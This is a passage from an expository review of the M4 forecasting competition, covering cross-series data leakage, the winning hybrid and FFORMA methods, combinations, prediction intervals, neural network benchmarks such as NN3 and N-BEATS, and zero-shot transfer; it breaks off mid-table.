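Each M4 series ends at its own date, so a method that learns from many series at once can train on data from the period it is meant to forecast. Suppose one series gives hotel bookings in a city up to December 2007, and another gives bookings in a neighbouring city up to December 2012. Bookings collapse in 2008 and early 2009, which falls in the test part of the first series and the training part of the second. A global model trained on both can learn that series with this shape are about to fall, which nobody could have known in December 2007. A local model is trained only on the first series, so it lacks this advantage. Entrants could not filter out these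 cases because the organisers withheld the start dates.

A team of 24 students and an instructor at the University of Tartu showed how much an entrant could gain from related series. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, describe a method they call the correlator. It works in four steps:

1. Take the last 14 days of the series to forecast.
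2. Compare them with every 14-day stretch in all 4,227 daily series that has at least 14 more days after it.
3. If the best match has a correlation of at least 0.9999, take the 14 days that follow it.
4. Shift and stretch those days to fit the level and variability of the original series, and use them as the forecast.

The team also skipped matches whose continuation varied far more than the series itself. Where they found no match, they used the median of five ordinary forecasts. That median alone would have scored an OWA of 0.995 on the daily data, almost the same as the naive forecast. With the correlator, the team scored 0.930 and came second on the daily series, even though a bug had restricted the correlator to the first half of them.

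After fixing the bugs, Ingel and colleagues found matches for 518 daily series, 12% of the total. The OWA on these series was 0.092, an error more than 90% below the naive forecast's. With a looser threshold of 0.999, the OWA for all daily series would have been 0.863.

Leakage from the future explains only part of this success. Once the start dates were public, the team found that the correlator had used later data in 26% of cases. When they restricted it to earlier data, the OWA rose from 0.903 to 0.917, so about 85% of the gain over the ordinary forecasts remained.

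A genuine economic series should not repeat another's past this exactly, so the team suspects faults in the databases behind M4. They searched for longer matches and found 1,004, some of them thousands of days long. In 12 cases, the end of a series repeats its own beginning. In 202 cases, the end of each series matches the beginning of the other, as if someone had cut a series in two and swapped the halves. One series looks like another cut into three pieces and reassembled in the wrong order. Some pairs have the same published start date but match only after a shift, so the published dates may also be wrong. If so, the 26% figure is uncertain too, because it relies on those dates.

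The problem is smaller at the other frequencies. The correlator found matches for 6% of the hourly series and for less than 3% of the weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly ones. In total, it could forecast 2,535 of the 100,000 series this way. If those series are about as hard as the rest, near-exact copying could lower a good method's overall OWA by roughly 0.01. This is less than the 0.017 gap between the first two entries, but enough to matter in a close comparison. The calculation covers only near-perfect matches. A large neural network can also pick up looser similarities, such as a shared recession, without a purpose-built correlator, and these are much harder to count.

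The data from the 1982 competition had the same fault. Talagala's *tsdataleaks* (2024) describes a software package that automates the same kind of search, and applies it to that competition's yearly series. The search found seven matches, three of which would have helped an entrant. In the other four, the matching series ended too soon to reveal the test values.

Organisers could run such a search before releasing their data. Ingel and colleagues also recommend publishing the start dates so that entrants can exclude later data, but dates would also make the leaks easier to exploit and might help people identify the series. Ending every series on the same date would prevent leaks from the future, but all the test values would come from the same few years, and a single recession could decide the ranking.

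## The M4 results and the winning methods

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won M4 with a method that combines exponential smoothing with a neural network. Its sMAPE was 9.4% lower than that of Comb, the organisers' reference method, which averages three smoothing forecasts. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes the runner-up, which uses machine learning to weight several ordinary forecasts. No entry that relied on machine learning alone was as accurate as Comb.

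### The ranking

Accounts of M4 give different numbers of methods. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports 248 contestants from 46 countries, of whom only 49 submitted valid forecasts. The organisers' main results paper has 61 methods in its title because it adds the organisers' own 12 reference methods to these 49. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports 50 completed entries.

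The table gives the official scores of the top six entries and some others. Legaki and Koutsouri's version of Theta was the best entry that used a single statistical method.

| Rank | Entry | Type | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | Hybrid | 11.37 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| 2 | Montero-Manso and colleagues (FFORMA) | Combination | 11.72 | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues | Combination | 11.85 | 1.547 | 0.841 |
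| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | Combination | 11.70 | 1.571 | 0.842 |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | Combination | 11.84 | 1.554 | 0.843 |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | Combination | 11.89 | 1.565 | 0.848 |
| 8 | Legaki and Koutsouri | Single method | 11.99 | 1.601 | 0.861 |
| | Theta | Benchmark | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
| | Comb | Benchmark | 12.56 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| | Best pure machine learning entry | Neural network | 12.89 | 1.682 | 0.915 |
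| | Naive2 | Benchmark | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

Smyl came first on both measures, leading the next best entry by 2.7% on sMAPE but only 0.7% on MASE. The next five entries were almost level, and their order depended on the measure. Jaganathan and Prakash would have come second on sMAPE alone, and Pawlikowski and colleagues on MASE alone.

Smyl's method beat Comb by 9.4% on sMAPE and 7.6% on MASE. Its gains over Theta were the reverse, at 7.6% on sMAPE and 9.4% on MASE.

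Petropoulos and Makridakis call M4 the start of a "forecasting spring" and cite Smyl's 19.3% improvement over Naive2. Naive2's error was 19.3% higher than Smyl's, so Smyl's was 16% lower than Naive2's. For M3, they put Theta's advantage over Naive2 at 2.46%, but this is the difference between the two sMAPE scores in percentage points. Theta's error in M3 was also 16% lower than Naive2's. Progress since 2000 is easier to see by comparing Smyl's method with Theta on the same M4 series.

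Part of that progress came from a small change to Theta. Legaki and Koutsouri applied Theta after a Box-Cox transformation of the data, which can range from leaving the values alone to taking their logarithms. This closed nearly half the gap in OWA between Theta and the winner. Castle and colleagues found that the choice in M4 is mainly between these two extremes, and that logarithms usually work better. On a logarithmic scale, damping the trend means damping the percentage growth rate, which suits economic series that grow by a fairly steady percentage. After the competition, Castle and colleagues proposed a simplified version of Theta with logarithms, which has an OWA of 0.865.

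### Where the order changes

The overall ranking does not show the large differences between frequencies. *FFORMPP* (2019), a later paper on choosing methods based on the features of a series, gives the MASE of the top three at each frequency. The table also includes Naive2 and the entry by Castle and colleagues, which came first on the hourly data.

| MASE | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
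|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 0.89 |
| FFORMA | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 0.81 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 2.16 | 2.64 | 0.87 |
| Castle and colleagues | 3.26 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 2.30 | 3.28 | 0.80 |
| Naive2 | 3.97 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 3.28 | 2.40 |

Smyl's method won on the yearly and monthly series, which make up 71% of the collection. On daily data, both Smyl's method and FFORMA did worse than a forecast that repeats the last value. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) admits to concentrating on the three largest groups, but adds that later work confirmed a real weakness on daily and weekly data.

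Pawlikowski and colleagues' daily score was 19% below that of the naive forecast, on data where most methods do not improve on it. They may have used the copied stretches of data that Ingel and colleagues found. This is a guess, but it is hard to see how else they could have gained so much. If they had only matched the naive forecast on the daily series, their overall OWA would have been about 0.85, level with sixth place instead of third.

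Darin and Stellwagen, the makers of ForecastPro, won on the weekly data. They ran their software with a selection measure that matched the competition's, then reviewed the forecasts and revised those that looked inadequate. Such a review is feasible for the 359 weekly series but not for the 48,000 monthly ones. Second place depends on the measure. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* ranks FFORMA second on MASE, while Petropoulos and Makridakis rank the entry by Petropoulos and Svetunkov second.

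### How Smyl's hybrid works

A neural network that learns from thousands of series needs them on a common scale and, usually, with their seasonality removed. Researchers normally remove the seasonality beforehand with a separate program. Smyl objected that such programs were not designed to prepare data for neural networks and tend to be least reliable at the end of a series, where the forecast begins. In Smyl's hybrid, the seasonal adjustment is part of the model, and training tunes it to make the forecasts more accurate.

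1. **Smooth each series.** For a monthly series with values $y_t$, the method tracks a level $l_t$ and a seasonal ratio $s_t$:

$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1 - \alpha)\,l_{t-1} \qquad\qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1 - \beta)\,s_t$

Each monthly series has 14 parameters of its own, namely $\alpha$, $\beta$ and twelve starting ratios. Smyl left out the trend term of the Holt-Winters method because the network supplies the trend.

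2. **Put the recent values on a common scale.** The method divides them by their seasonal ratios and by the latest level, then takes logarithms. Take the museum's five months again, with adjusted values of 102, 109, 111, 113 and 120. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the final level is 115.3 and the inputs are −0.12, −0.06, −0.04, −0.02 and 0.04. A real monthly input covers at least a full year. The network also receives the subject of the series, such as finance or industry.

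3. **Run the shared network.** All series of one frequency use the same type of recurrent network, which reads a series in order and carries a memory from one step to the next. Smyl used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks with "dilated" layers, which take their memory from several steps back. The monthly network has four layers, which look back 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. It produces all 18 forecasts at once.

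4. **Reverse the scaling.** Suppose the network's first three outputs are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Undoing the logarithm gives growth of about 3%, 4% and 5% above the level. Multiplying by the level and by the museum's ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 gives forecasts of 59.4, 72.0 and 97.0 thousand visitors.

5. **Correct all the parameters together.** Training compares forecasts with known values inside the training part and works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then adjusts the network's weights, using every series, and each series' own smoothing parameters.

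6. **Average many versions.** The submitted forecast is an average over several training runs and several stages of each run.

The hybrid is therefore partly global and partly local. The network learns what trend usually follows a given recent history, while the smoothing formulas handle the size and seasonality of each series.

#### The loss function

Smyl first planned to minimise the absolute error, but the forecasts tended to be too high, probably because of the logarithms. The final version uses the pinball loss, which gives different penalties to high and low forecasts. For an actual value $y$ and a forecast $f$, both on the network's scale, the loss is

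$\tau\,(y - f)\ \text{ if } y \ge f, \qquad (1 - \tau)\,(f - y)\ \text{ if } f > y$

For quarterly data, $\tau$ was 0.45, so a forecast that was too high received a 22% larger penalty than one that was too low by the same amount. For monthly data, $\tau$ was 0.49, which made the two penalties nearly equal.

A difference between two logarithms is close to a percentage difference, so this loss is more like sMAPE than MASE. That probably helps explain why Smyl's lead was larger on sMAPE.

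The loss also includes a penalty on levels that fluctuate. The penalty is the average squared difference between consecutive percentage changes in the level, so a level that grows by exactly 2% every month has no penalty. Without it, the level can include some of the seasonality, and the network then fits spurious seasonal patterns instead of the trend. Smyl thinks the method might not have won without this penalty.

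#### The ensemble

Smyl averaged forecasts from about six to nine training runs, which differed because each started from random values. Within each run, Smyl also averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data.

Smyl used an "ensemble of specialists" for all but the monthly and quarterly series, where it would have taken too much computing. For the yearly data, the ensemble has five models, each first trained on a random subset of the series. After each pass, the algorithm checks how well every model does on every series and assigns each series to its best four models for the next pass. A model that does well on steadily growing series, for example, is therefore trained on more of them. Each yearly forecast is the average of 96 forecasts (six runs × four passes × four models).

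It is hard to say which of these parts contributed most to the win, because Smyl describes most of their effects without numbers. Replacing the dilated layers with ordinary ones made the forecasts slightly worse, and removing the memory made them much worse. In earlier work, the specialists had improved accuracy on M3's monthly data by about 3%, but the gain was not stable.

Smyl's earlier attempts suggest that the treatment of seasonality was important. Before M4, Smyl had trained neural networks on M3 data, using a separate program to remove seasonality. The networks beat the classical methods on the yearly series, which have no seasonality, but not on the monthly ones. Smyl's Bayesian smoothing models beat the classical methods on every part of M3, and Smyl based the M4 entry's treatment of seasonality on them.

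### How FFORMA works

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) combines the forecasts of existing methods. It learns how much weight to give each method based on the features of the series.

1. **Hold back recent data.** For each training series, FFORMA withholds the last values, as a competition organiser would.
2. **Describe the series.** It calculates 42 features of the remaining data, such as the strength of the trend and seasonality, the correlation between neighbouring values, and spectral entropy, a measure of how irregular the series is. Features that make sense only for seasonal data are set to zero for other series, as *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) explains.
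3. **Run nine methods.** Li, Kang and Li (2019), in *Forecasting with time series imaging*, list them as the naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast, the naive forecast with drift, Theta, automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, TBATS (a smoothing model for complicated seasonality), an autoregression on seasonally adjusted data, and a small neural network fitted to each series. FFORMA records each method's error on the withheld values.
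4. **Learn the weights.** A program called XGBoost builds a long sequence of decision trees, each of which corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones. The trees turn the 42 features into nine weights that add up to 1.
5. **Forecast.** FFORMA recalculates the features from the full training part, runs the nine methods again, and averages their forecasts with the learned weights.

In the fourth step, the trees give each method $m$ a score $p_m$, and the weights are $w_m = e^{p_m} / \sum_k e^{p_k}$. If $L_m$ is the method's error on a series, training minimises the weighted average error over all series, according to the pseudocode in *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022). For one series this average is

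$\bar{L} = \sum_m w_m L_m$

Differentiating with respect to one score gives

$\frac{\partial \bar{L}}{\partial p_m} = w_m\,(L_m - \bar{L})$

Training therefore raises the score of any method whose error is below the current average and lowers the scores of the others. Suppose there are three methods with equal weights and errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.8. The average error is 1.2, so the third method loses weight and the first two gain it, with the first gaining more than the second.

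Although the method is meant to combine forecasts, for any group of series with the same features this objective is lowest when all the weight goes to the one method with the lowest average error. The weights presumably stay spread out because training stops before they reach that extreme. The objective also doesn't account for errors that cancel when forecasts are averaged. If the museum has 64 thousand visitors and two methods predict 60 and 70, their errors are 4 and 6, and equal weights give a loss of 5. The combined forecast of 65 is off by only 1.

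*Deep Learning and Linear Programming* reports that FFORMA did better by taking a weighted average of its nine methods than by picking the single best method for each series, and that its OWA was 14% lower than that of a simple average of the nine.

A simple average of FFORMA's nine methods is a weak comparison, because the pool includes methods such as the naive forecast that do badly on many series. Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median of only four methods, the same four for every frequency, and their OWA was about 1% higher than FFORMA's. Most of what FFORMA learned may be how to avoid bad methods, which a forecaster can also do by choosing the pool carefully.

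Later variants support this. Li and colleagues replaced the 42 features with ones that image-recognition software extracts from pictures of the series, and got a MASE of 1.57, compared with FFORMA's 1.55. *FFORMPP* predicts the error of each of 12 methods and takes the median forecast of those with the lowest predicted errors. When it combines four, six or eight methods, its MASE is also 1.57, but with two or ten it rises to about 1.67.

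### Combinations

The organisers' 2018 results paper classes 12 of the 17 most accurate methods as combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. *On the M4.0 forecasting competition* (Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) counts 15 combinations in the top 25. These results support combining much more strongly than M3 did, because many teams combined different methods in different ways and did well.

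Castle and colleagues entered the average of two forecasts, one based on damped growth rates and the other on a simple autoregression. The average was about as good as the better of the two on yearly, weekly and hourly data, and clearly better than either on quarterly and monthly data. They considered adding a forecast similar to Theta but decided against it, which they now call a mistake. Adding it after the competition lowered their OWA from 0.865 to 0.849, mostly by improving the yearly forecasts.

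Petropoulos also combined the top six entries by taking the median of their forecasts. This median has a statistically significantly better average rank than any single entry, but on the competition's own accuracy measures it is only on a par with those six. Both results can hold because the median of six forecasts is never the worst of them on any series, which helps its average rank even if it is seldom the best. Nobody could have chosen this combination before the results were known.

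The M4 results don't seem to justify abandoning ARIMA models. ARIMA is part of FFORMA's pool, and it's one of the three methods in both the fifth-placed combination and David Shaub's seventh-placed one. Nikolopoulos and colleagues rank it second, behind Theta, among the standard single methods they recommend as benchmarks. According to Petropoulos and Makridakis, however, Michael Gilliland of the software company SAS thinks M4 should end the use of ARIMA models.

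They also ask whether the credit for averaging Theta, ARIMA and exponential smoothing should go to the team that combined them or to the people who invented them. Nikolopoulos has a stake in the answer because he co-invented Theta, but the question matters for reading the ranking, since a "new" method may consist mostly of old ones.

### Prediction intervals

Among the 20 entries with prediction intervals, the organisers single out Smyl and FFORMA for the accuracy of their 95% intervals. For both methods, the share of values that fell inside the intervals was within about one percentage point of 95%, and the organisers know of no earlier methods that had done so well. Forecasting methods usually make their intervals much too narrow, as the business school INSEAD notes in its account of the results.

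Smyl had the best interval score (MSIS), at 12.2, compared with 14.3 for FFORMA and 15.2 for Castle and colleagues. Smyl trained separate networks for the intervals, using the MSIS formula without its denominator as the loss. An advantage of neural networks is that they can be trained to minimise almost any measure an organiser chooses.

The intervals had good overall coverage, but Smyl found that actual values fell below the lower limit more often than they rose above the upper one, so the intervals were a little too high. Castle and colleagues improved their more conventional intervals after the competition by allowing for uncertainty about the model's parameters. This reduced their MSIS from 15.2 to 13.1, which would have been second.

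### "Statistical" against "machine learning"

The most disputed finding is that none of the six pure machine learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. According to INSEAD's summary, pure machine learning and neural networks did worse than standard statistical methods.

Six entries, like M3's single neural network, are too few to show whether the methods were weak or only the programs that implemented them. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts only eight entries that used machine learning at all, and the other two finished first and second.

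Researchers at Amazon objected to the categories themselves. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* describes the distinction as "probably of a tribal nature". As its authors read the organisers' papers, "statistical" in practice means variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" means either neural networks and random forests or everything else. They point out that the usual contrasts do not match these groups:

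- Damped smoothing counts as statistical but is not linear, while some machine learning methods are.
- Croston's method for intermittent demand is a statistical standard, but it began as a procedure without a probability model.
- The organisers had criticised machine learning for neglecting uncertainty, yet methods from that field produced highly accurate intervals in M4.

The Amazon researchers prefer to classify methods by properties such as whether they are local or global. This classification suggests a reason for the results. A neural network has too many parameters to estimate from the few dozen values of one series, but it can learn them from thousands of series. Networks fitted to one series at a time had mixed results in earlier studies, and global networks have done better.

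The top two entries in M4 both learn from many series. But FFORMA barely beat combinations that treat each series separately, so the case for global learning in M4 depends mostly on Smyl's entry.

Jocelyn Barker of Microsoft instead distinguished between structured and unstructured models. Spiliotis (2022), one of M4's organisers, cites both the Microsoft and Amazon commentaries for a similar idea, that machine learning methods find relationships in the data rather than assuming a trend and seasonality. Smyl's method falls between the two, since it assumes a form for the seasonality but learns the trend.

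Google's Brundage (2019) called the competition "a huge success" in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, but saw differences between its data and the problems practitioners work on, and compared it with a Kaggle contest on web traffic. Nikolopoulos and colleagues complain that the M competitions have left out series with intermittent demand for 40 years, although they estimate that 60% of the items in an inventory are spare parts with this kind of demand. In *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, Riba, Malan and Mudimu (2023) object to averaging across 100,000 series, because a method that is poor overall may still be the best for some of them.

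The extra accuracy of a method has to be weighed against its computing time. On an eight-core cloud machine, Theta forecast all 100,000 series in 13 minutes, while automatic exponential smoothing took about 15 hours and automatic ARIMA about 50. A large retailer may have only a few hours each night to forecast as many products. Neural networks are at less of a disadvantage when a global network is trained once and used many times. In an example from the Amazon commentary, a recurrent network took an hour to train and then 0.1 seconds per forecast, compared with 0.03 seconds for exponential smoothing.

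In their reply, Petropoulos and Makridakis largely conceded the point about the categories. They wrote that there was no reason to keep the "artificial distinction" and that users should choose whatever works best at the lowest cost. But they still described Smyl's method as a combination of the two approaches, and they maintained that M4 had proved complex methods to be much more accurate than simple ones. That is true of Smyl's entry but less clear for the next five, most of which average fairly simple forecasts.

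Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) reviewed forecasting contests on Kaggle. They confirmed that ensembles that learn across series forecast well, and found that neural networks do too. The poor results of the six machine-learning entries in M4 therefore probably reflect how those teams used machine learning, or the short and mostly unrelated series, more than a general weakness of the approach.

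## Neural networks tested on the three datasets, from 2006 onward

The M3 and M4 competitions gave little evidence about neural networks because few teams entered one. Researchers have since tested many more networks on the same series. Simple statistical methods usually beat them until 2018, but from 2019, networks trained on all the series together beat the best earlier scores on M3, M4 and Tourism.

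### The NN3 competition

Sven Crone's 2006 follow-up to M3, known as NN3, used 111 of M3's monthly series. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) summarises the results, which were published in 2011 and cover 22 neural networks and related methods and 11 statistical methods.

| Method | Type | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Statistical | 14.89 | 1.13 |
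| Illies | Neural network | 15.18 | 1.25 |
| ForecastPro | Statistical | 15.44 | 1.17 |
| Damped smoothing | Statistical | 15.90 | 1.17 |
| Flores | Neural network | 16.31 | 1.20 |
| The neural network from M3 | Neural network | 16.81 | 1.21 |

No network beat Theta on sMAPE, and only the one by Illies beat damped smoothing. Four networks did better than M3's single neural entry, so there had been some progress since 1998. Illies's network came third on sMAPE but eleventh on MASE, so the choice of measure again affected the ranking.

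NN3 had only 111 series, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. *N-BEATS* compares two neural methods on 277 monthly M4 series and gives a standard error of 0.16 points for the difference in sMAPE. For 111 similar series, the standard error would be about 0.26 points, nearly as large as Theta's lead of 0.29 over Illies. Networks had no clear advantage in NN3, but the results don't establish that the best network was worse than Theta.

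### The 2018 study

Makridakis and colleagues began their own comparison after reading a journal article that reported very accurate neural network forecasts of stock prices. They wanted to replicate the result because stock prices are close to random walks, but their emails to the authors got no reply.

"Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods: Concerns and ways forward" (2018) used 1,045 monthly M3 series with 81 to 126 training months each. Ahmed and co-authors had compared eight machine learning methods on these series in 2010, without including any statistical methods. The 2018 study added eight statistical methods and two recurrent networks, one of them an LSTM, the type of network Smyl later used in M4. All the methods were local, so each network was trained on a single series.

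The first test was to forecast one month ahead, for each of the 18 test months in turn. The two best networks, a multilayer perceptron and a Bayesian version of it, went on to a second test, which was to forecast all 18 months from one origin. The multilayer perceptron has one layer of units between its inputs and its output.

| Method | One month ahead, sMAPE | 18 months, sMAPE | 18 months, MASE | Computing time (naive = 1) |
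|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 7.23 | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 7.12 | 11.26 | 0.92 | 57 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 7.19 | 11.28 | 0.89 | 74 |
| Bayesian network | 8.17 | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.39 | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Naive2 | 8.58 | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| LSTM | 11.67 | – | – | – |

These were the only two of the ten machine learning methods that beat Naive2 one month ahead. Over 18 months, both networks were less accurate than the best statistical methods on sMAPE and MASE. The Bayesian network's error was 11% higher than Theta's on sMAPE but only 3% higher on MASE, and its MASE was lower than those of simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method.

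Overfitting explains much of this. The largest perceptron in the study used the last five months as inputs and had 11 units in its middle layer, for a total of 78 weights. Even the longest series, with 126 training months, gave only 121 examples of five months followed by a sixth. The LSTM fitted the training data more closely than exponential smoothing did, with a fitting error of 1.84 against 2.30, but its forecasts were far worse.

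The networks had an advantage because the researchers tried ten ways of preparing the data for the perceptron, compared them on the test values, and kept the one with the best MASE. Another option would have lowered its one-month sMAPE from 8.39 to 7.96, which is still worse than every statistical method except Naive2. The statistical methods also had an advantage, since most were chosen for their good record on M3.

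The study also tried several ways of forecasting more than one month ahead. The simplest is to forecast one month, treat that forecast as data, and repeat. For the Bayesian network, training a separate network for each of the 18 months took 14 times as long and raised the sMAPE from 12.09 to 12.71. A single short series probably has too few examples to train a network for the more distant months.

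### How N-BEATS works

The M4 organisers had concluded that hybrids and combinations were the way to improve forecasts. Researchers at the company Element AI and the research institute Mila set out to challenge this with N-BEATS, a neural network that, unlike Smyl's hybrid, has no built-in smoothing formula. It is a global method, with one network for all the series of a given frequency.

N-BEATS consists of a chain of blocks. Each block receives a stretch of history and produces a forecast and a "backcast", which is its approximation of the history it received. The network subtracts the backcast from the history and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the forecasts from all the blocks. If block $\ell$ receives $x_\ell$ and produces the backcast $\hat{x}_\ell$ and the forecast $\hat{y}_\ell$, then

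$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \sum_\ell \hat{y}_\ell$

Suppose the museum counts its visitors every half-year, and the last four counts were 105, 105, 125 and 125 thousand. Two blocks could handle the series like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Next | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to block 1 | 105 | 105 | 125 | 125 | | |
| Output of block 1 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
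| Input to block 2 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | | |
| Output of block 2 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Final forecast | | | | | 145 | 145 |

The first block accounts for the trend, which leaves only the seasonal pattern for the second.

Inside a block, several layers turn the input into a short list of coefficients $\theta_i$. The block multiplies each coefficient by a pattern $v_i$ and adds up the results:

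$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_i \theta_i v_i$

For example, the first block's forecast of 140 and 150 is 140 times the flat pattern (1, 1) plus 10 times the rising pattern (0, 1). The block computes its backcast the same way, using a separate set of coefficients and patterns.

In the generic version of N-BEATS, the network learns the patterns during training and has 30 blocks. In the interpretable version, the first three blocks can use only smooth curves, and the next three only sine and cosine waves, so a user can see the trend and the seasonality separately. This restriction barely reduces accuracy on M4, where the OWA is 0.797 for the generic version and 0.798 for the interpretable one.

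The subtraction step helps. In tests with smaller ensembles of the generic version, the full design had an OWA of 0.803 on M4. When every block received the original history instead of the remainder, the OWA rose to 0.822, about the same as Smyl's winning 0.821. A network of the same size that used no subtraction and took its forecast only from the last block scored 1.030, worse than Naive2.

#### The ensemble

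Each version's forecast is the median of the forecasts from 180 networks. There are ten networks, each with a different random start, for every combination of six history lengths (two to seven times the horizon) and three loss functions (sMAPE, MASE and MAPE). The competitions and later papers scored methods on these measures, so training directly optimizes the measures used for scoring.

Much smaller ensembles do nearly as well. With 18 networks, the generic version's OWA was 0.803, compared with 0.797 for the full ensemble. In *Neural Forecasting at Scale* (2021), Chatigny, Wang and colleagues reached 0.816 with six networks, still slightly better than Smyl's score.

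They also replicated the full ensemble of both versions with the original code and got an OWA of 0.793, against the published 0.795. Training the ensemble would take more than 13 days on a single graphics processor, compared with minutes for Theta. Their variant, in which networks given different lengths of history share most of their layers, takes about eight days and scores 0.796.

### How much N-BEATS improved on earlier methods

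*N-BEATS* uses a different error measure for each dataset, following earlier papers on that dataset. The scores below are for the ensemble of both versions of the model.

| Dataset | Measure | Previous best | N-BEATS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | OWA | 0.821 (Smyl) | 0.795 | 3% |
| M3 | sMAPE | 12.71 (a 2019 variation on Theta) | 12.37 | 3% |
| Tourism | MAPE | 19.35 (Baker and Howard) | 18.52 | 4% |

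The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because they come from measures that score forecasts differently. The table doesn't show, for instance, that N-BEATS improved more on Tourism than on M3.

The M4 result is the most convincing of the three. N-BEATS beat Smyl's method by a larger margin than Smyl's method beat the runner-up. N-BEATS was significantly more accurate than Smyl's method on 18 of 31 groups of M4 series, divided by frequency and subject. It was significantly less accurate on only one, though that group contains 10,975 monthly series about firms and products. On the weekly, daily and hourly series together, N-BEATS scored 0.840, which was better than Smyl's 0.920 but much worse than the 0.742 of Pawlikowski and colleagues.

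N-BEATS's improvement on the Tourism dataset is less impressive than it first looks. The comparison leaves out Brierley's Kaggle entry because it had no yearly forecasts. Combining Baker and Howard's yearly forecasts with Brierley's quarterly and monthly ones would give a MAPE of 18.94, which would reduce the improvement from 4% to 2%. The Kaggle teams were also aiming for a low MASE, while a third of the N-BEATS networks were trained to minimize MAPE, the measure used in the comparison.

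N-BEATS also came after the test values for all three datasets were public. Its developers followed the proper procedure of choosing its settings on the last part of the training data, but unlike Smyl, they had access to the test values.

### Training on M4 to forecast M3 and Tourism

A global network can also forecast series from a dataset it was never trained on, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (2020) explains why N-BEATS should be good at this. N-BEATS keeps its weights fixed after training but calculates new coefficients for every series, so it adapts to each one much as a local method does.

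Chatigny and colleagues trained N-BEATS on M4 and applied it to M3 and Tourism. They first divided each stretch of history by its largest value, because a network can fail badly on numbers much larger or smaller than those it was trained on. This scaling made the network slightly less accurate on M4, raising the OWA from 0.793 to 0.806.

They trained the network in three ways. The first used M4's own horizons, and the second used the horizons of the target dataset. The third also used the target dataset's horizons, but trained for longer on some frequencies and included older parts of the M4 series. The table gives the scores of the generic version.

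| Training | M3, sMAPE | Tourism, MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| On the target dataset | 12.47 | 18.47 |
| On M4, target's horizons, older data | 12.36 | 18.90 |
| On M4, target's horizons | 12.67 | 20.16 |
| On M4, M4's horizons | 12.72 | 24.14 |
| Theta, for comparison | 13.01 | 20.88 |

With the best training, the M4 network did as well on M3 as a network trained on M3, and nearly as well on Tourism as one trained on Tourism. It beat Theta on both. However, someone without the Tourism test values would not have known which kind of training to choose, and the wrong kind gives a higher MAPE than the seasonal naive forecast's 21.25.

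The horizons matter for Tourism because its monthly series require forecasts for 24 months, but the M4 network produces only 18. It has to use its own forecasts as input to predict the last six months. M3 and M4 have the same horizons, so the small difference between 12.67 and 12.72 probably comes only from randomness in training.

The last six months probably don't explain the whole increase on Tourism. They make up 15% of the forecasts, so their average error would have to rise by about 26 percentage points to move the overall average from 20.16 to 24.14. The length of the input history may also contribute. N-BEATS sets this length as a multiple of the forecast horizon, so the yearly M4 networks use 12 to 42 years of history, while the average yearly Tourism series has 20 years of training data.

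Chatigny and colleagues matched networks to series by frequency wherever they could, using monthly networks for monthly series and so on. They could not do this for M3's 174 "other" series, whose interval is unknown, so they used the quarterly network. These series account for less than 4% of M3's forecasts, so a poor match would barely affect the total.

Training on series of the same frequency as the target is not enough if there is little training data or the target is hard to predict. On daily prices of US funds and market indexes, the M4 network had an OWA of 1.165, worse than repeating the last price. On monthly prices its OWA was 0.963, better than the naive forecast but worse than Theta's 0.913. M4 has far fewer daily series than monthly ones. The later models pretrained on many collections apply the same idea to far more data.

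### The 2022 comparison on M3

After the 2018 study, critics told Makridakis and his co-authors that they had not used the full power of deep learning (networks with many layers). In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with four types of global network from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting software. They took the median forecast of 50 networks of each type, and also the median of all 200. Their main statistical benchmark was the median of the forecasts from automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing.

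| Method | 1,045 monthly series, sMAPE | All 3,003 series, sMAPE | Minutes for the 1,045 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical median | 10.97 | 13.04 | 78 |
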